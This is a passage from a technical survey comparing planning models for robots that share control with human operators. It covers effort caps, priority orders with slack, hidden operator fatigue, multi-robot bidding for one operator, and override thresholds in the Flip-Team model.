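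In any SSP with a cap, the best policy may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary SSP that meets the usual conditions has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Ruling out randomization makes the capped problem much harder to solve, because finding the best fixed policy is NP-hard and no known method is fast on every large instance.

With randomization allowed, the planner can use linear programming. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s during a trip. In a competence-aware system, s would include the last level of autonomy and a would include the next one. The program minimizes Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a) under these conditions:

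- the robot leaves the start state once more than it enters it;
- it leaves every other state except the goals as often as it enters it;
- it enters a goal exactly once;
- Σ x(s, a) · ρ(s, a) is no greater than the cap.

The probability of taking action a in state s is then x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state.

A cap on human effort also implies a weight on it. In the example, raising the cap from 9 to 10 lowers the task cost by 20/11, from 25.45 to 23.64, and 20/11 is exactly the weight at which A and C tie. On another trip, the same cap could imply a weight of 0.1 or 50. A fixed weight keeps the trade-off between effort and task cost constant and lets the amount of help vary between trips, while a fixed cap does roughly the opposite.

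A cap can also be impossible to meet. None of the three plans has an effort below 1, so a cap of 0.5 leaves the robot with no plan. Switching to manual control is unlikely to help, because it usually requires the most human effort.

Even a little help can greatly improve a system's results if the system uses it well. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) tested a way to ration help to an AI agent, with the help coming from a stronger model rather than a person. On one type of task, the agent succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took 7.8 interventions per task. With rationed help, it succeeded 62.5% of the time and used 1.0 interventions per task, more than the expected 0.8. A robot that underestimates how often a driver will override it could likewise exceed its cap, even if its plan was expected to stay within it.

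### A cap on every trip

In the example, the person's effort averages 9 but is either 12 or 1 on any one trip. If one operator handles all the trips, this may not matter much, and a dispatcher could schedule plan A for when that operator is fresh. But if each trip has a different passenger, almost three quarters of the passengers bear more effort than the cap allows.

Choosing plan B may not solve this, because its effort of 8 is also an average. It could mean an 80% chance of a takeover that takes an effort of 10. To keep every trip within a limit, the planner must track how much effort the person has already used. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) does this for interventions in general. Its model stores the remaining budget in the state, subtracts what each intervention uses and excludes any that would use more than what is left. Tracking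 a budget of 9 in whole units would create up to ten times as many states.

A competence-aware system has an additional difficulty because it doesn't know in advance how much effort an attempt will require from the person. If watching takes 1 unit of effort and an override takes another 10, the robot needs 11 units left in its budget before it can make a supervised attempt, however unlikely the override is. With a total budget of 9, it could never make one. If the robot uses up its budget in front of a door it can't open, it is stuck there.

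### A priority order with slack

The other option is to rank the objectives. The planner first finds the lowest possible task cost. Then, among the plans whose task cost exceeds that minimum by no more than an allowance called slack, it picks the one with the least human effort. This order is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

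In the example, the lowest task cost is 20. With no slack, the robot has to use plan A. With a slack of 10, it can accept a task cost of up to 30, so plan B is the best single plan. Choosing A or C with equal probability also has an expected task cost of 30 but lowers the expected human effort to 6.5. If human effort comes first and there is no slack, the robot uses plan C.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) applies this idea to a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. Of the two objectives, travel time comes first while the driver is attentive, with a slack of 10 seconds, and the driver's fatigue comes first when the driver is tired. The fatigue cost of a road is proportional to the time spent on it if a tired driver is driving by hand, and is otherwise tiny. An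 attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step. The model treats the driver's state as known, though in practice the car would have to infer it. On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the resulting plan sends an attentive driver along a fairly direct route and a tired one along a longer route on which the car can drive itself.

Wray and colleagues prove that no single set of weights can reproduce some policies of this kind. In their four-state counterexample, two states allow the right actions only with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and even then only as a tie, while the other two need those weights reversed. The proof does not rule out a weighted sum for tired drivers, because the human cost ρ in a competence-aware system can depend on the state. A designer can include tiredness in the state and make ρ for manual driving five times as high when the driver is tired.

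Wray and colleagues adapted value iteration to solve their model. The planner solves for the first objective, removes every action worse than the best one by more than a small margin η, and then solves for the second objective with the remaining actions. On maps of ten cities, this took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as value iteration with a weighted sum. For New York, with 3,608 states, their method took about 16,200 seconds and the weighted sum about 14,500. A graphics processor cut the time for their method to 526 seconds.

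The method's weakness is that its margin applies to each decision separately. To guarantee that the total loss stays within the slack δ, Wray and colleagues set the margin η to (1 − γ)δ, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later costs. If δ is 10 seconds and γ is 0.99, each decision may lose only a tenth of a second. The car then can't take even one six-second detour, although it would fit within the total slack. An SSP has no discounting, so γ is 1 and the margin is zero. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the margin, but they then lose the guarantee.

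Miura and colleagues note that policies found this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead treat the priority order as a series of capped problems. The planner finds the minimum task cost, then minimizes human effort with task cost capped at that minimum plus the slack. Their algorithm starts with an ordinary SSP solver such as LRTDP and then builds linear programs only for the states that matter. On search-and-rescue problems with about 88 million states, a linear program over the whole problem solved no instances under limits of one hour and two gigabytes of memory. The new algorithm solved 28 of 30 in one setting and generated only a few thousand states on average. This is encouraging for competence-aware systems, where each added level multiplies the number of states.

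Slack has an advantage over a cap when the designer doesn't know what is achievable, because slack is measured from the best possible value, so some plan always satisfies it. Miura and colleagues prove that a proper optimal policy exists if the problem has at least one proper policy and every improper policy has infinite cost under the first objective.

The order of the objectives therefore matters. Task cost can safely come first because every action has a positive task cost. Putting human effort first may not be safe, because a robot can wait alone without requiring any human effort. Suppose a robot faces a door it can't open, and having the operator open it has a human-effort cost of 4. If human effort comes first with a slack below 4, the robot has to wait at the door forever. In an SSP, the tiny fatigue cost that Wray and colleagues put on all other roads would prevent this, because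 an endless wait would then have an infinite cost.

### Which results would still hold

Basich and colleagues don't say which of the properties they proved would fail under a cap or a priority order, but the proofs give a good indication.

The safety guarantee of gated exploration still holds, and the robot's estimates of the person's responses still converge, because neither proof depends on costs.

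A cap on human effort creates a bigger problem for the definition of competence, which assumes that one level of autonomy is best. Under a cap, the best policy might use manual control at a door with probability 8/11 and let the robot act alone otherwise, in which case neither level is the robot's competence.

The best level of autonomy at one door can also depend on doors elsewhere in the building. If a cap covers the whole trip, a door that starts to need more help leaves less of the allowance for the others, including doors that the robot would reach only on a different branch of its plan. With a weighted sum, the best level depends only on what lies ahead. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, find that optimal policies under a lexicographic order keep many of the convenient properties of policies for a single objective, and that policies under a cap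 do not. A priority order with slack probably behaves like a cap in this respect, since the planner solves it as a series of capped problems.

Convergence to level-optimality also needs a new proof. The existing argument requires that small errors in the predicted responses have only small effects on the best achievable cost, which may not hold under a cap. Suppose the cap is 8 and the robot may not randomize. Plan B just meets the cap at a task cost of 30. If the robot slightly overestimates the chance of an override and calculates B's effort as 8.01, it has to use plan C, at a cost of 40. Randomizing between A and C removes this jump, but then the robot no longer has a single best level.

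### What counts as effort

All three methods need a numerical measure of the person's effort, and reasonable measures can rank policies differently. *AURA* (2026), on robots that navigate city streets with human help, uses both the share of time under human control and the number of takeovers per unit of time. When people stay in control longer at each takeover, they take over less often, because one long takeover covers several moments that would each have needed a short one, but the total time under human control goes up. A designer who minimizes interruptions would therefore choose longer takeovers than one who minimizes working time.

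In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give each such measure its own cost instead of choosing between them. In their model, several AI agents share one person, and there are separate costs for notifying the person of a question, for the time they take to answer, and for each period in which a task remains unfinished. If an agent finds the answer itself and withdraws its question in time, only the notification has a cost. Wang and colleagues show that no rule that ranks the questions one agent at a time is optimal, because each answer delays all the others. Their policy, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, had 18–31% lower costs on average than three standard rules. For a robot that shares its operator with others, ρ should depend on how busy the operator is.

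Averages hide this kind of congestion. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much operator time one robot needed while practising manual tasks, and estimated from this that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. At 30.8%, the operator would be free more than two-thirds of the time, but if each robot needed help independently, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time, and all but one of them would have to wait.

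Asking for help less often isn't always better for the person either. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that frequent requests cause frustration and alert fatigue, while rare ones can leave an operator unaware of what the robot is doing. They used hand-set rewards to train a tunnel-exploring robot to decide when to call its operator. The robot gains 1 point for a step with progress and loses 1 for a step without. It gains between 6 and 11 points for an alert that leads to useful help, and loses 1 for an alert that turns out to be unnecessary. These rewards discourage pointless alerts but subtract nothing for the operator's time when the help is useful, which is equivalent to setting w to zero in the weighted sum for every successful request.

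None of these measures asks people how burdened they feel. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, did ask, in an experiment with 12 participants and two real robots. One robot had an arm and picked up trash, and the other carried it away. Each participant had 25 minutes to clear six pieces under each of three arrangements:

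| Arrangement | Average pieces collected |
| --- | --- |
| The participant operates the robots throughout | 2.7 |
| The participant helps only when a robot asks | 1.6 |
| The robots work alone | 0 |

The robots working alone tended to get stuck in loops, for example searching a table for something they had already dropped. Both arrangements with human help did significantly better. The difference between those two was not statistically significant, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a real one. Robots that got help on request collected nearly as many of the easier items as robots under full human operation (1.0 pieces against 1.2), but less than half as many of the harder ones (0.66 against 1.5).

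After each session, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and perceived performance. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three arrangements (p = 0.064). Mental demand, physical demand and effort did differ significantly, but no planned comparison between operating the robots throughout and helping on request was significant. Some participants said that helping on request was less tiring. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, with full operation first, so practice or fatigue may have affected both the scores and the amount of trash.

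A designer could not calculate w from these results. Helping on request meant 1.1 fewer pieces were collected per session, but Hasegawa and colleagues do not report how many minutes of work it saved the participants. The questionnaire can't replace that figure because it rates a whole session, while ρ needs a value for each action at each level. A weighted sum also treats an effort of 8 as twice an effort of 4, and nobody has shown that a workload score of 80 is twice as bad for a person as a score of 40.

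## Choosing who is in control: varying operators and uncertain overrides

A weight on human effort accounts for how much effort helping takes, but not for how good the help is. In a competence-aware system (CAS), the human transition function τ predicts the result of a takeover from the task state and the action alone, so its prediction is the same for a driver in the first hour of a shift and in the ninth. Two other research groups model the person, or the robot's motion, in more detail, but their planners choose only who is in control and have no range of autonomy levels.

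### An operator whose condition is hidden

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with several operators, some human and some automatic. At each time step, the planner picks one operator to choose the robot's action. How well a human operator performs depends on factors the planner can't see, such as fatigue or skill.

The model describes each operator by:

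- a set of hidden conditions, such as alert and tired;
- for each condition, the probability that the task moves from one state to another while the operator is in control;
- the probability of passing from one condition to another, which can differ between an operator who is in control and one who is resting.

The planner can observe the task state but not the conditions, so the problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process. The planner maintains a belief, which is a probability for each condition, and updates it from the results of the operator's work, without needing a camera on the operator's face.

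Their main example is a drone that has to take a good photo at each of four places and keeps trying at each until it succeeds. An alert human takes a good photo with probability 0.9, a tired human with probability 0.3 and the autopilot with probability 0.6. If b is the probability that the human is alert, the human's chance of a good photo is 0.3 + 0.6b, which is higher than the autopilot's if b is above 0.5.

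The human starts out alert. After each step in control they stay alert with probability (1/2)^(1/n), so the chance that they are tired reaches 50% after n steps. Once tired, they never recover, even if they rest. For n = 7, the probability of staying alert is about 0.906 per step, and Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs:

| Photos so far, all by the human | Probability that the human is alert | Chance that the next photo is good |
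| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.90 |
| One, good or bad | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Two, the second good | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Two, the second bad | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Three, the last two bad | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The first photo adds no information, because the human is known to start out alert. After one later failure the human is still slightly better than the autopilot, but after two failures in a row the autopilot should take over. A planner that looks further ahead might give the human another try even when b is a little below 0.5, since a good photo would suggest that they are still alert. Once the autopilot is in control, there is little reason to switch back, because the human doesn't recover and the planner gets no new information about them while they rest.

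A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so the planner can't list and solve every case. Costen and colleagues used a sampling method called POMCP. It draws a condition for the human from the current belief, simulates how the task might continue, and repeats this many times to estimate which operator is the better choice. For the drone, they ran three million simulations.

A CAS can't do this with τ. If the human is alert half the time, their average success rate is 0.6, the same as the autopilot's, so a planner that uses only the average has no basis for choosing between them. With a good belief about whether the human is alert, it could use the human when their success rate is 0.9 and avoid them when it is 0.3. τ can describe a human who fails, so Costen and colleagues' objection that the first CAS paper assumes a perfect human driver goes too far as a criticism of the model. But τ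 can't describe a human whose failure rate changes for reasons hidden from the planner. Basich and colleagues accept a related point about the human cost ρ, and suggest that a model of the human's condition like this one would improve it.

### A drone and a computer game

Costen and colleagues compared their planner with two simpler ones over 2,000 simulated drone flights for each value of n. One assumed that the human becomes tired after a fixed number of steps. The other drew the human's condition at random from the correct fatigue probabilities, without considering how the photos turned out. Their own planner, which maintains a belief about the human's condition, used the least fuel, but the gain was small. The averages for all three lay between roughly 520 and 545 units, a range of about 5%.

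The belief was more useful when the model of fatigue was wrong. In another test, the planners assumed n = 7 while the true value ranged from 1 to 13. When the human tired sooner than expected, the fixed-step planner kept giving them control and used much more fuel. The planner with a belief switched to the autopilot after bad photos, so its fuel use stayed closer to what it would have been with the right value of n.

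The other experiment used Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a catapult at pigs hidden in a structure. The level had five birds and six pigs. Before each shot, the planner chose between an automatic player and a simulated human, which was one of two programs. The better program had won an Angry Birds competition for AI players in 2013 and 2014. The worse one aimed at a random pig and ignored obstacles. The program never changed during a game, so the hidden condition was the simulated human's skill rather than fatigue.

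When the better program stood in for the human in 25%, 50% or 75% of games, the planner that kept a belief about the human's skill hit more pigs than one that used a single average model of the human. When nearly all games used the same program, there was little to learn about the human's skill, and the two planners did about equally well. The starting belief hardly mattered, since a planner that always began with a 50% chance of a skilled human did about as well as one that began with the correct probability, even though it had at most five shots to learn from.

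No human took part in either experiment, and building the model for a person would be harder than these tests suggest. Costen and colleagues estimated each program's success rates from 150 recorded games, and they knew which program was playing. Doing the same for a person would require sorting the recordings by whether the person was alert or tired, which nobody can observe directly.

### What the missing levels cost

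In this model, the reward depends only on how the task state changes, so it doesn't account for the human's effort. The planner therefore chooses the human whenever they would do even slightly better than the autopilot. A penalty for choosing the human would easily fix this.

The lack of middle levels is harder to fix. Without them, the planner can learn about the human only by putting them in control. That is acceptable for photos, but a car's planner would have to let the driver drive to learn whether they were fit to do so. In a CAS, the human gives approvals, refusals and overrides before or while the robot does the work itself. These signals could in principle also carry information about the person's condition, although the published CAS uses them only to predict further signals.

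To represent supervision by adding "the robot with a human watching" as another operator, the model would need a condition that two operators share. It lets each operator's condition change independently of the others', but the person watching the robot may later have to drive it. If watching tires them, they should also be tired when they drive.

The extension of the CAS to several changing operators, in *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, keeps the levels.

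### Several robots and one operator

When one person looks after several robots, the planner also has to decide which robot gets help. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) let the robots bid for it. They describe the human by one or more unknown skill parameters θ between 0 and 1, and the human's chance of success at a task depends on θ, for example as 0.4 + 0.3θ. Unlike fatigue in the drone example, θ stays the same throughout a run. They leave performance that changes over time to future work.

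At each step, the system does the following:

1. Each robot plans for itself, as if the human were always available to it.
2. It bids the difference in value between its best plan that starts with human help and its best plan that starts without.
3. The human helps the robot with the highest bid, provided that the bid is positive. The others carry on alone.
4. The result of the help updates a belief about θ that all the robots share.

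Helping one robot therefore affects the others, because it keeps the human busy for a step and shows how good the human is.

The second effect can make help worthwhile even when the robot that gets it would do better alone. Suppose a success is worth 5 to robot 1 and 100 to robot 2, and a failure is worth nothing. Robot 1 succeeds alone with probability 0.6 and robot 2 with probability 0.5. The human succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9θ at robot 1's task and 0.05 + 0.8θ at robot 2's, formulas that Costen and colleagues use in an experiment. If every θ is equally likely, these average 0.55 and 0.45, so neither robot would ask for help.

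Suppose the human helps robot 1 anyway. Robot 1 then does worse by 0.25 on average. But if the human succeeds, the average estimate of θ rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the human's estimated chance of succeeding at robot 2's task rises to 0.56. Asking the human to do robot 2's task is then worthwhile, with a gain of 5.9. The human succeeds at robot 1's task with probability 0.55, so robot 2's expected gain is about 3.25 and the team's net expected gain is about 3.

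Robot 1 plans only for its own tasks, so its bid leaves out this gain. Costen and colleagues correct for this with a bonus for reducing uncertainty. Each robot plans with the reward

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × the expected fall in the variance of θ

In the example, helping robot 1 lowers the variance from 0.083 to an average of 0.061. The bonus is a rough substitute for the real gain, because it is the same whether or not another robot can use the knowledge. The designer must also tune α for each application. The best values were between 0.4 and 0.6 in one experiment, and Costen and colleagues set it to 0.99 in another, where the rewards were on a different scale.

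Bidding greatly reduces computing time. A planner that treated two robots with ten tasks each as a single problem took about 10.5 minutes per decision, and about 193 minutes for three robots. With a well-chosen α, the bidding system performed as well for two robots in two minutes.

Costen and colleagues also tested bidding on four simulated robots that had to cross a city. A robot that failed on a stretch of its path was stuck until the human helped. The average reward was −132.07 with bidding and −200.44 with an earlier method by Dahiya and colleagues, which assumes that the human's success rates are known. In this test the rates were random and unknown, so the comparison mostly measures the harm of relying on wrong rates. On a more general map, bidding also beat the earlier method for every number of robots from two to eight. The reward per robot fell as the number of robots grew, since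 the human could help each one less often.

### What one request costs the others

A bid still reflects only one robot's situation and the shared belief about the human. Wang and colleagues give an example in which any such rule fails, where AI agents have questions for one person. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two tasks are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the total expected cost is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first.

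Then task C arrives. It costs only 0.5 per period, but its agent can't find the answer. Although A and B haven't changed, their order reverses, and the person should now answer B first, for a total of 7.360 compared with 7.650. A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person answers B, leaving the person free for C, whereas answering A first would probably make both B and C wait.

Wang and colleagues measure this effect with the pairwise price of shared attention, the extra expected cost when two tasks share one person instead of having one each. Suppose two tasks cost 4 and 1 per period, both can only wait for the person, and the person is available half the time. The person attends to the costlier task first, and the other waits two more periods on average, so the price is 2. A CAS could in principle add this price to the human cost ρ, but ρ depends on the state of one robot,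 while the price depends on what all the other robots need.

Having several operators creates the opposite problem of choosing which person should help. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, assign each robot failure to the operator with the highest expected reward, given each operator's past performance and current workload and the task's urgency. They tested this in simulation and with people. The robots spent less time idle and the work was spread more evenly than with random assignment, which is an easy method to beat. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, which tested a single exploring robot with people, leaves the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work.

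### When an override is worth attempting

In all of these models, the human always takes control when the planner assigns it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model, Flip-Team, describes a moving machine by continuous quantities such as height and speed. Either a human or an autopilot is in control, and at each time step each can do nothing or make a move to transfer control, at a cost of h for the human and a for the autopilot.

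If the human is in control, the autopilot takes over only if both make the move. If the autopilot is in control, the human takes over for certain when both make the move. When only the human makes it, this is an override, which works with probability p.

Let V_A be the expected future cost if the autopilot stays in control and V_H the expected future cost if the human takes over. While the autopilot is in control, the possible choices cost:

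- no move: V_A
- override: h + p·V_H + (1 − p)·V_A
- agreed handover: h + a + V_H

An override is at least as good as doing nothing if h + p·V_H + (1 − p)·V_A ≤ V_A. Subtracting (1 − p)·V_A from both sides leaves h + p·V_H ≤ p·V_A, and so

V_A − V_H ≥ h / p

An override is worth attempting only if the expected saving from human control is at least the takeover cost h divided by the probability p that the override works. If h is 3 and the expected saving is 5, an override is worth attempting at p = 0.9, where the minimum saving is 3.3, but not at p = 0.5, where it is 6.

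The same comparison shows that an agreed handover is better than an override if the saving is above a / (1 − p). An override can therefore be the best choice only if h / p is at most a / (1 − p), that is, if p is at least h / (h + a). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the values in their experiment, this threshold is 0.6. At p = 0.7, the autopilot should stay in control if the saving is below 0.43, the human should override if it is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handover if it is above 0.67.

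Below the threshold, the printed rule is wrong. At p = 0.3, it prescribes an agreed handover once the saving exceeds a / (1 − p), or 0.29. But a handover costs h + a = 0.5, so at a saving of 0.4 the team would lose 0.1. The correct limit below the threshold is h + a. The paper doesn't state this correction, but it follows from its table of costs.

### What p measures

Banik and Hovakimyan describe p as the human's propensity to override, which depends on things like trust and workload. In the formula, however, p is the chance that an override works once the human has decided on it, and the human bears the cost h even if it fails. If p were instead the chance that the human intervenes, the expected cost of the override would be p·h, because a human who did nothing would bear no cost. Then p would cancel out of the rule, and intervening would be worthwhile whenever the saving exceeded h.

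The difference also matters for their proposed way to learn p, which counts how often the human overrides while the autopilot is in control and hasn't asked for a handover. Suppose a driver's overrides always work but are needed on only a tenth of the steps. The count gives 0.1 instead of 1, so the limit h / p is ten times too high. A better autopilot gets fewer overrides, which makes an override seem less useful.

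Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibrating p on real operators to future work. In an earlier paper on the same model, *Flip Co-op* (2025), they write that nobody can measure p directly. They suggest there that p reflects a disagreement between the human and the autopilot about costs and would be 1 if the two agreed. As an alternative, they set p to 1 and give each side its own costs.

### A three-second descent

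For general motion, this method would need a grid of heights and speeds. Banik and Hovakimyan avoid the grid by using linear equations of motion and making every cost proportional to the square of the distance from the target. In one dimension, all the expected costs are then multiples of that square, which cancels out of the comparison, so a computer can work out in advance who should be in control at each time step, whatever the distance.

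In an example from the 2025 paper, the time left determines whether the human or the autopilot has the lower total cost. Under human control, the distance from the target shrinks by 9% per step, and each step costs 1.2 times the squared distance. Under the autopilot, the distance shrinks by 6% per step, and each step costs 1.0 times the squared distance. If takeovers are free and whoever starts stays in control, the human has the lower total cost only if at least nine steps remain. With fewer steps, the faster approach doesn't reduce the distance enough to offset the higher cost multiplier.

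The takeover cost also grows with the square of the distance, so it is close to zero near the target, even though taking over there surely still requires a person's attention. In two dimensions, such as height and speed, the human may be better in some situations and worse in others at the same moment. The exact costs then no longer have the simple form the method requires, so its results are only approximate.

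The 2026 paper tests Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that has to descend to a target height. The "human" is a controller that corrects errors quickly at a high cost, and the autopilot corrects them more slowly and cheaply. Averages over 1,000 runs were:

| Strategy | Total cost | Changes of control | Time under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
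| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human while the error is above 1 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the cost of keeping the human in control throughout, and 11% lower than the cost of keeping the autopilot in control throughout. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which don't match its table.) The rule based on the error did worst, probably in part because it calls in the human when the error is large, which is when a takeover adds the most cost.

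Banik and Hovakimyan gave Flip-Team the values of p in advance, setting them by hand to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main part of the descent and 0.4 near the end. In their plotted policy, the human overrides the autopilot even in the early steps, where p is below the 0.6 threshold and an override can't be the best choice. The cost of 40.5 may therefore not be the lowest possible. The descent also lasts only three seconds, and it is hard to imagine a person giving up or taking control about twice in that time.

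### A human who is always watching

A CAS does not model failed takeover attempts or distinguish seizing control from receiving it by agreement. It also needs a finite set of states. A grid with 100 heights and 100 speeds would have 10,000 states before adding any levels of autonomy, whereas Flip-Team stores two small matrices for each time step. A CAS can already represent the takeover cost, though, as a cost for changing levels.

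The two models also represent the person differently. A CAS uses the feedback profile λ to predict when the person will override, and plans around that. Flip-Team calculates when the person should override and assumes that they try to do so at exactly those times, so it cannot represent the distrustful operator from the door example.

With only two modes, Flip-Team also can't account for the burden of supervision. The human is always ready to step in while the autopilot flies, and the model adds no penalty for watching, so letting the human stop would never improve a plan. The autopilot can only offer to hand over control completely; it can't request approval for a single maneuver and then carry it out itself. The model assumes that the handover always succeeds, even when the human is so inattentive that an override would succeed only three times in ten. In the 2016 driving model by Wray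 and colleagues, such a handover could fail.

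## What the models assume about the task, the levels and the person

Every planner described so far simplifies the person it works with, but they do so in different ways. The table compares six of them.

| System | Levels | What the planner remembers about the person | What it observes | Source of the human model | People in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus delivery robot (2020) | Four | The last level used | The task state | Learned from responses | Simulated |
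| Amherst car (2022) | Four | The last level used | The task state | Learned from responses | Simulated |
| Car at a blocked lane (2022) | Three | The last level used | The task state | Learned from responses | Simulated |
| Car that hands over to its driver (2016) | Two: car or driver | Who is in control | The route, but not the driver's attention | A second model of the driver's attention | Simulated |
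| Drone with a tiring operator (2022) | Two: human or autopilot | A belief about fatigue | The task state, but not fatigue | Set by the researchers | Simulated |
| Flip-Team quadrotor (2026) | Two: human or autopilot | Who is in control | The drone's motion | Set by the researchers | Simulated |

The competence-aware systems have the most levels of autonomy but store very little information about the person. The drone planner tracks how its operator is doing but can only choose who flies.

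None of these tests involved real people. Electric Elves did run for months among real users, but its agents could only decide, ask or postpone. Mirsky and colleagues argue that simulated partners are useful for finding failures but can't replace evidence from people about learning, trust or autonomy.

### How fast the problem grows

In the earlier example of a task with 1,000 states and 5 actions, four levels increase the number of state-action pairs from 5,000 to 80,000. A ten-level scale like Sheridan and Verplank's would increase it to 500,000.

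The planner's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, because the level of an attempt determines the level stored afterwards. If the robot tries a door under supervision, every state it can reach next has "supervised" as its last level, so storing the level doesn't make the list of possible next states four times longer.

Storing the last level is only worthwhile if something depends on it. In the Amherst simulation, neither the printed costs nor the driver's rules depend on it. The four copies of each state therefore have the same true cost-to-go, and a planner given this information could drop the stored level, which would reduce the 80,000 pairs in the example to 20,000.

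Extra features can enlarge the model far more than extra levels can. In one variant of the Amherst simulation, the car could also detect whether there were vehicles behind it, to its left and to its right, whether it had been waiting, whether it was day or night, and whether the weather was sunny, rainy or snowy. Including all six features in the plan would multiply the number of states by 2⁵ × 3 = 96, increasing the 80,000 pairs to about 7.7 million. Basich and colleagues therefore start with few features and add others only when they improve the predictions of the person's responses.

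### A transition function that never changes

Because the robot never revises its transition function T, the designers have to get it right in advance. In their 2021 paper, Basich and colleagues assume only that T is right where κ allows the robot to act autonomously. The 2022 assumption is stricter because it covers every situation where the person would ever allow the robot to do so. κ can grow to include new situations, and T has to be right for them before the robot has tried them.

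Suppose T gives each push on a door a success rate of 0.8, but the true rate is 0.1. If each push costs 1, the robot calculates an expected cost of 1.25 for opening the door without help. The true average is 10, twice the cost of manual control in the earlier example. If nobody overrides the robot at the unsupervised level, it gets no sign that anything is wrong. A hundred failed pushes leave T unchanged, so the robot makes the same choice on the next delivery.

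Counting the failures would be an easy way to correct T, but Basich and colleagues leave this out because they are studying how a robot learns about its own competence rather than how it improves its model of the world. They suggest that designers could fix T with a software update if it turns out to be wrong.

### When the robot isn't sure of its state

An SSP assumes that the planner always knows which state it is in. The blocked-lane simulation satisfies this assumption by treating "unknown" as one of the possible positions of the oncoming vehicle, so the state is known even when the car can't see the lane. But the state doesn't record how long the car has been waiting, so the chance of finding a vehicle when the car edges out is the same after one second as after twenty.

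This trick doesn't help when the robot mistakes one state for another. Suppose light and heavy doors are equally common and the robot's sensor identifies them correctly 80% of the time. The operator, who can see the door, approves 95% of requests at light doors and 10% at heavy ones. If the robot records each response under the door type it thinks it sees, it will learn the following approval rates:

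- doors that look light: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78
- doors that look heavy: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27

More data will make these figures more precise, but they won't get any closer to 0.95 and 0.1.

If the robot already knew the operator's habits, it could use a refusal to correct a sensor reading. A refusal at a door that looks light would raise the probability that the door is heavy from 20% to about 82%. But the robot is still learning those habits, and the refusal could also come from a strict operator at a light door. Some statistical methods estimate the operator's habits and the door's true state together, by dividing each response among the states it might belong to. The convergence proof for competence-aware systems doesn't cover these methods, because it assumes that the robot records every signal under the right state.

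It is also unclear what competence means when the state is uncertain. Suppose the levels have these costs, which are invented:

| Level | Light door | Heavy door | Equal chance of either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Supervised | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Unsupervised | 1 | 21 | 11 |

If the robot knows the type of door, the best level is unsupervised operation for a light door and manual control for a heavy one. If it can't tell, supervised operation has the lowest cost when the probability of a heavy door is between about 7% and 60%, although it isn't the best level for either type of door. Middle levels can therefore be useful even when the robot predicts the person's responses perfectly, as long as it is unsure about the door.

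The definition of competence assigns one level to each state, so it doesn't cover this case. In 2022, Basich and colleagues suggested that competence could depend instead on what the robot observes. In the example, the robot's competence would be supervised operation for a door that looks light and manual control for one that looks heavy. A better sensor would then raise its competence, which seems right.

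*An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, the 2023 dissertation, extends the model to partially observable tasks. Its version for several operators, called a contextual competence-aware system, can represent strictly more situations than the original model.

The dissertation also deals with feedback based on what a person expects the robot to do next. For example, a driver may brake on a straight road because they think the car is about to turn into a busy side street. The standard model would record the braking as an override of driving straight ahead, and the car could wrongly learn that the driver objects to going straight.

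### Asking the same question again

The lack of memory also matters after a refusal. Suppose κ allows only manual control and verified operation for a certain maneuver, and the driver refuses half of all requests. At the Amherst costs, a request costs 2, a refusal adds 3 and manual control costs 10. Leaving out the cost of the maneuver itself, the car's options are:

- ask until the driver approves: V = 2 + 0.5 × (3 + V), so V = 7
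- ask once, then hand over if the driver refuses: 2 + 0.5 × (3 + 10) = 8.5
- hand over immediately: 10

The planner would choose to keep asking, which is correct if each answer is independent of the earlier ones. But suppose half of all drivers always approve this maneuver and the other half never do. The refusal rate is still 0.5, but a driver who has refused once will refuse every time. The plan to keep asking, with its calculated expected cost of 7, then never ends for half of the drivers. Asking once and then handing over still has an expected cost of 8.5 and is now the best option.

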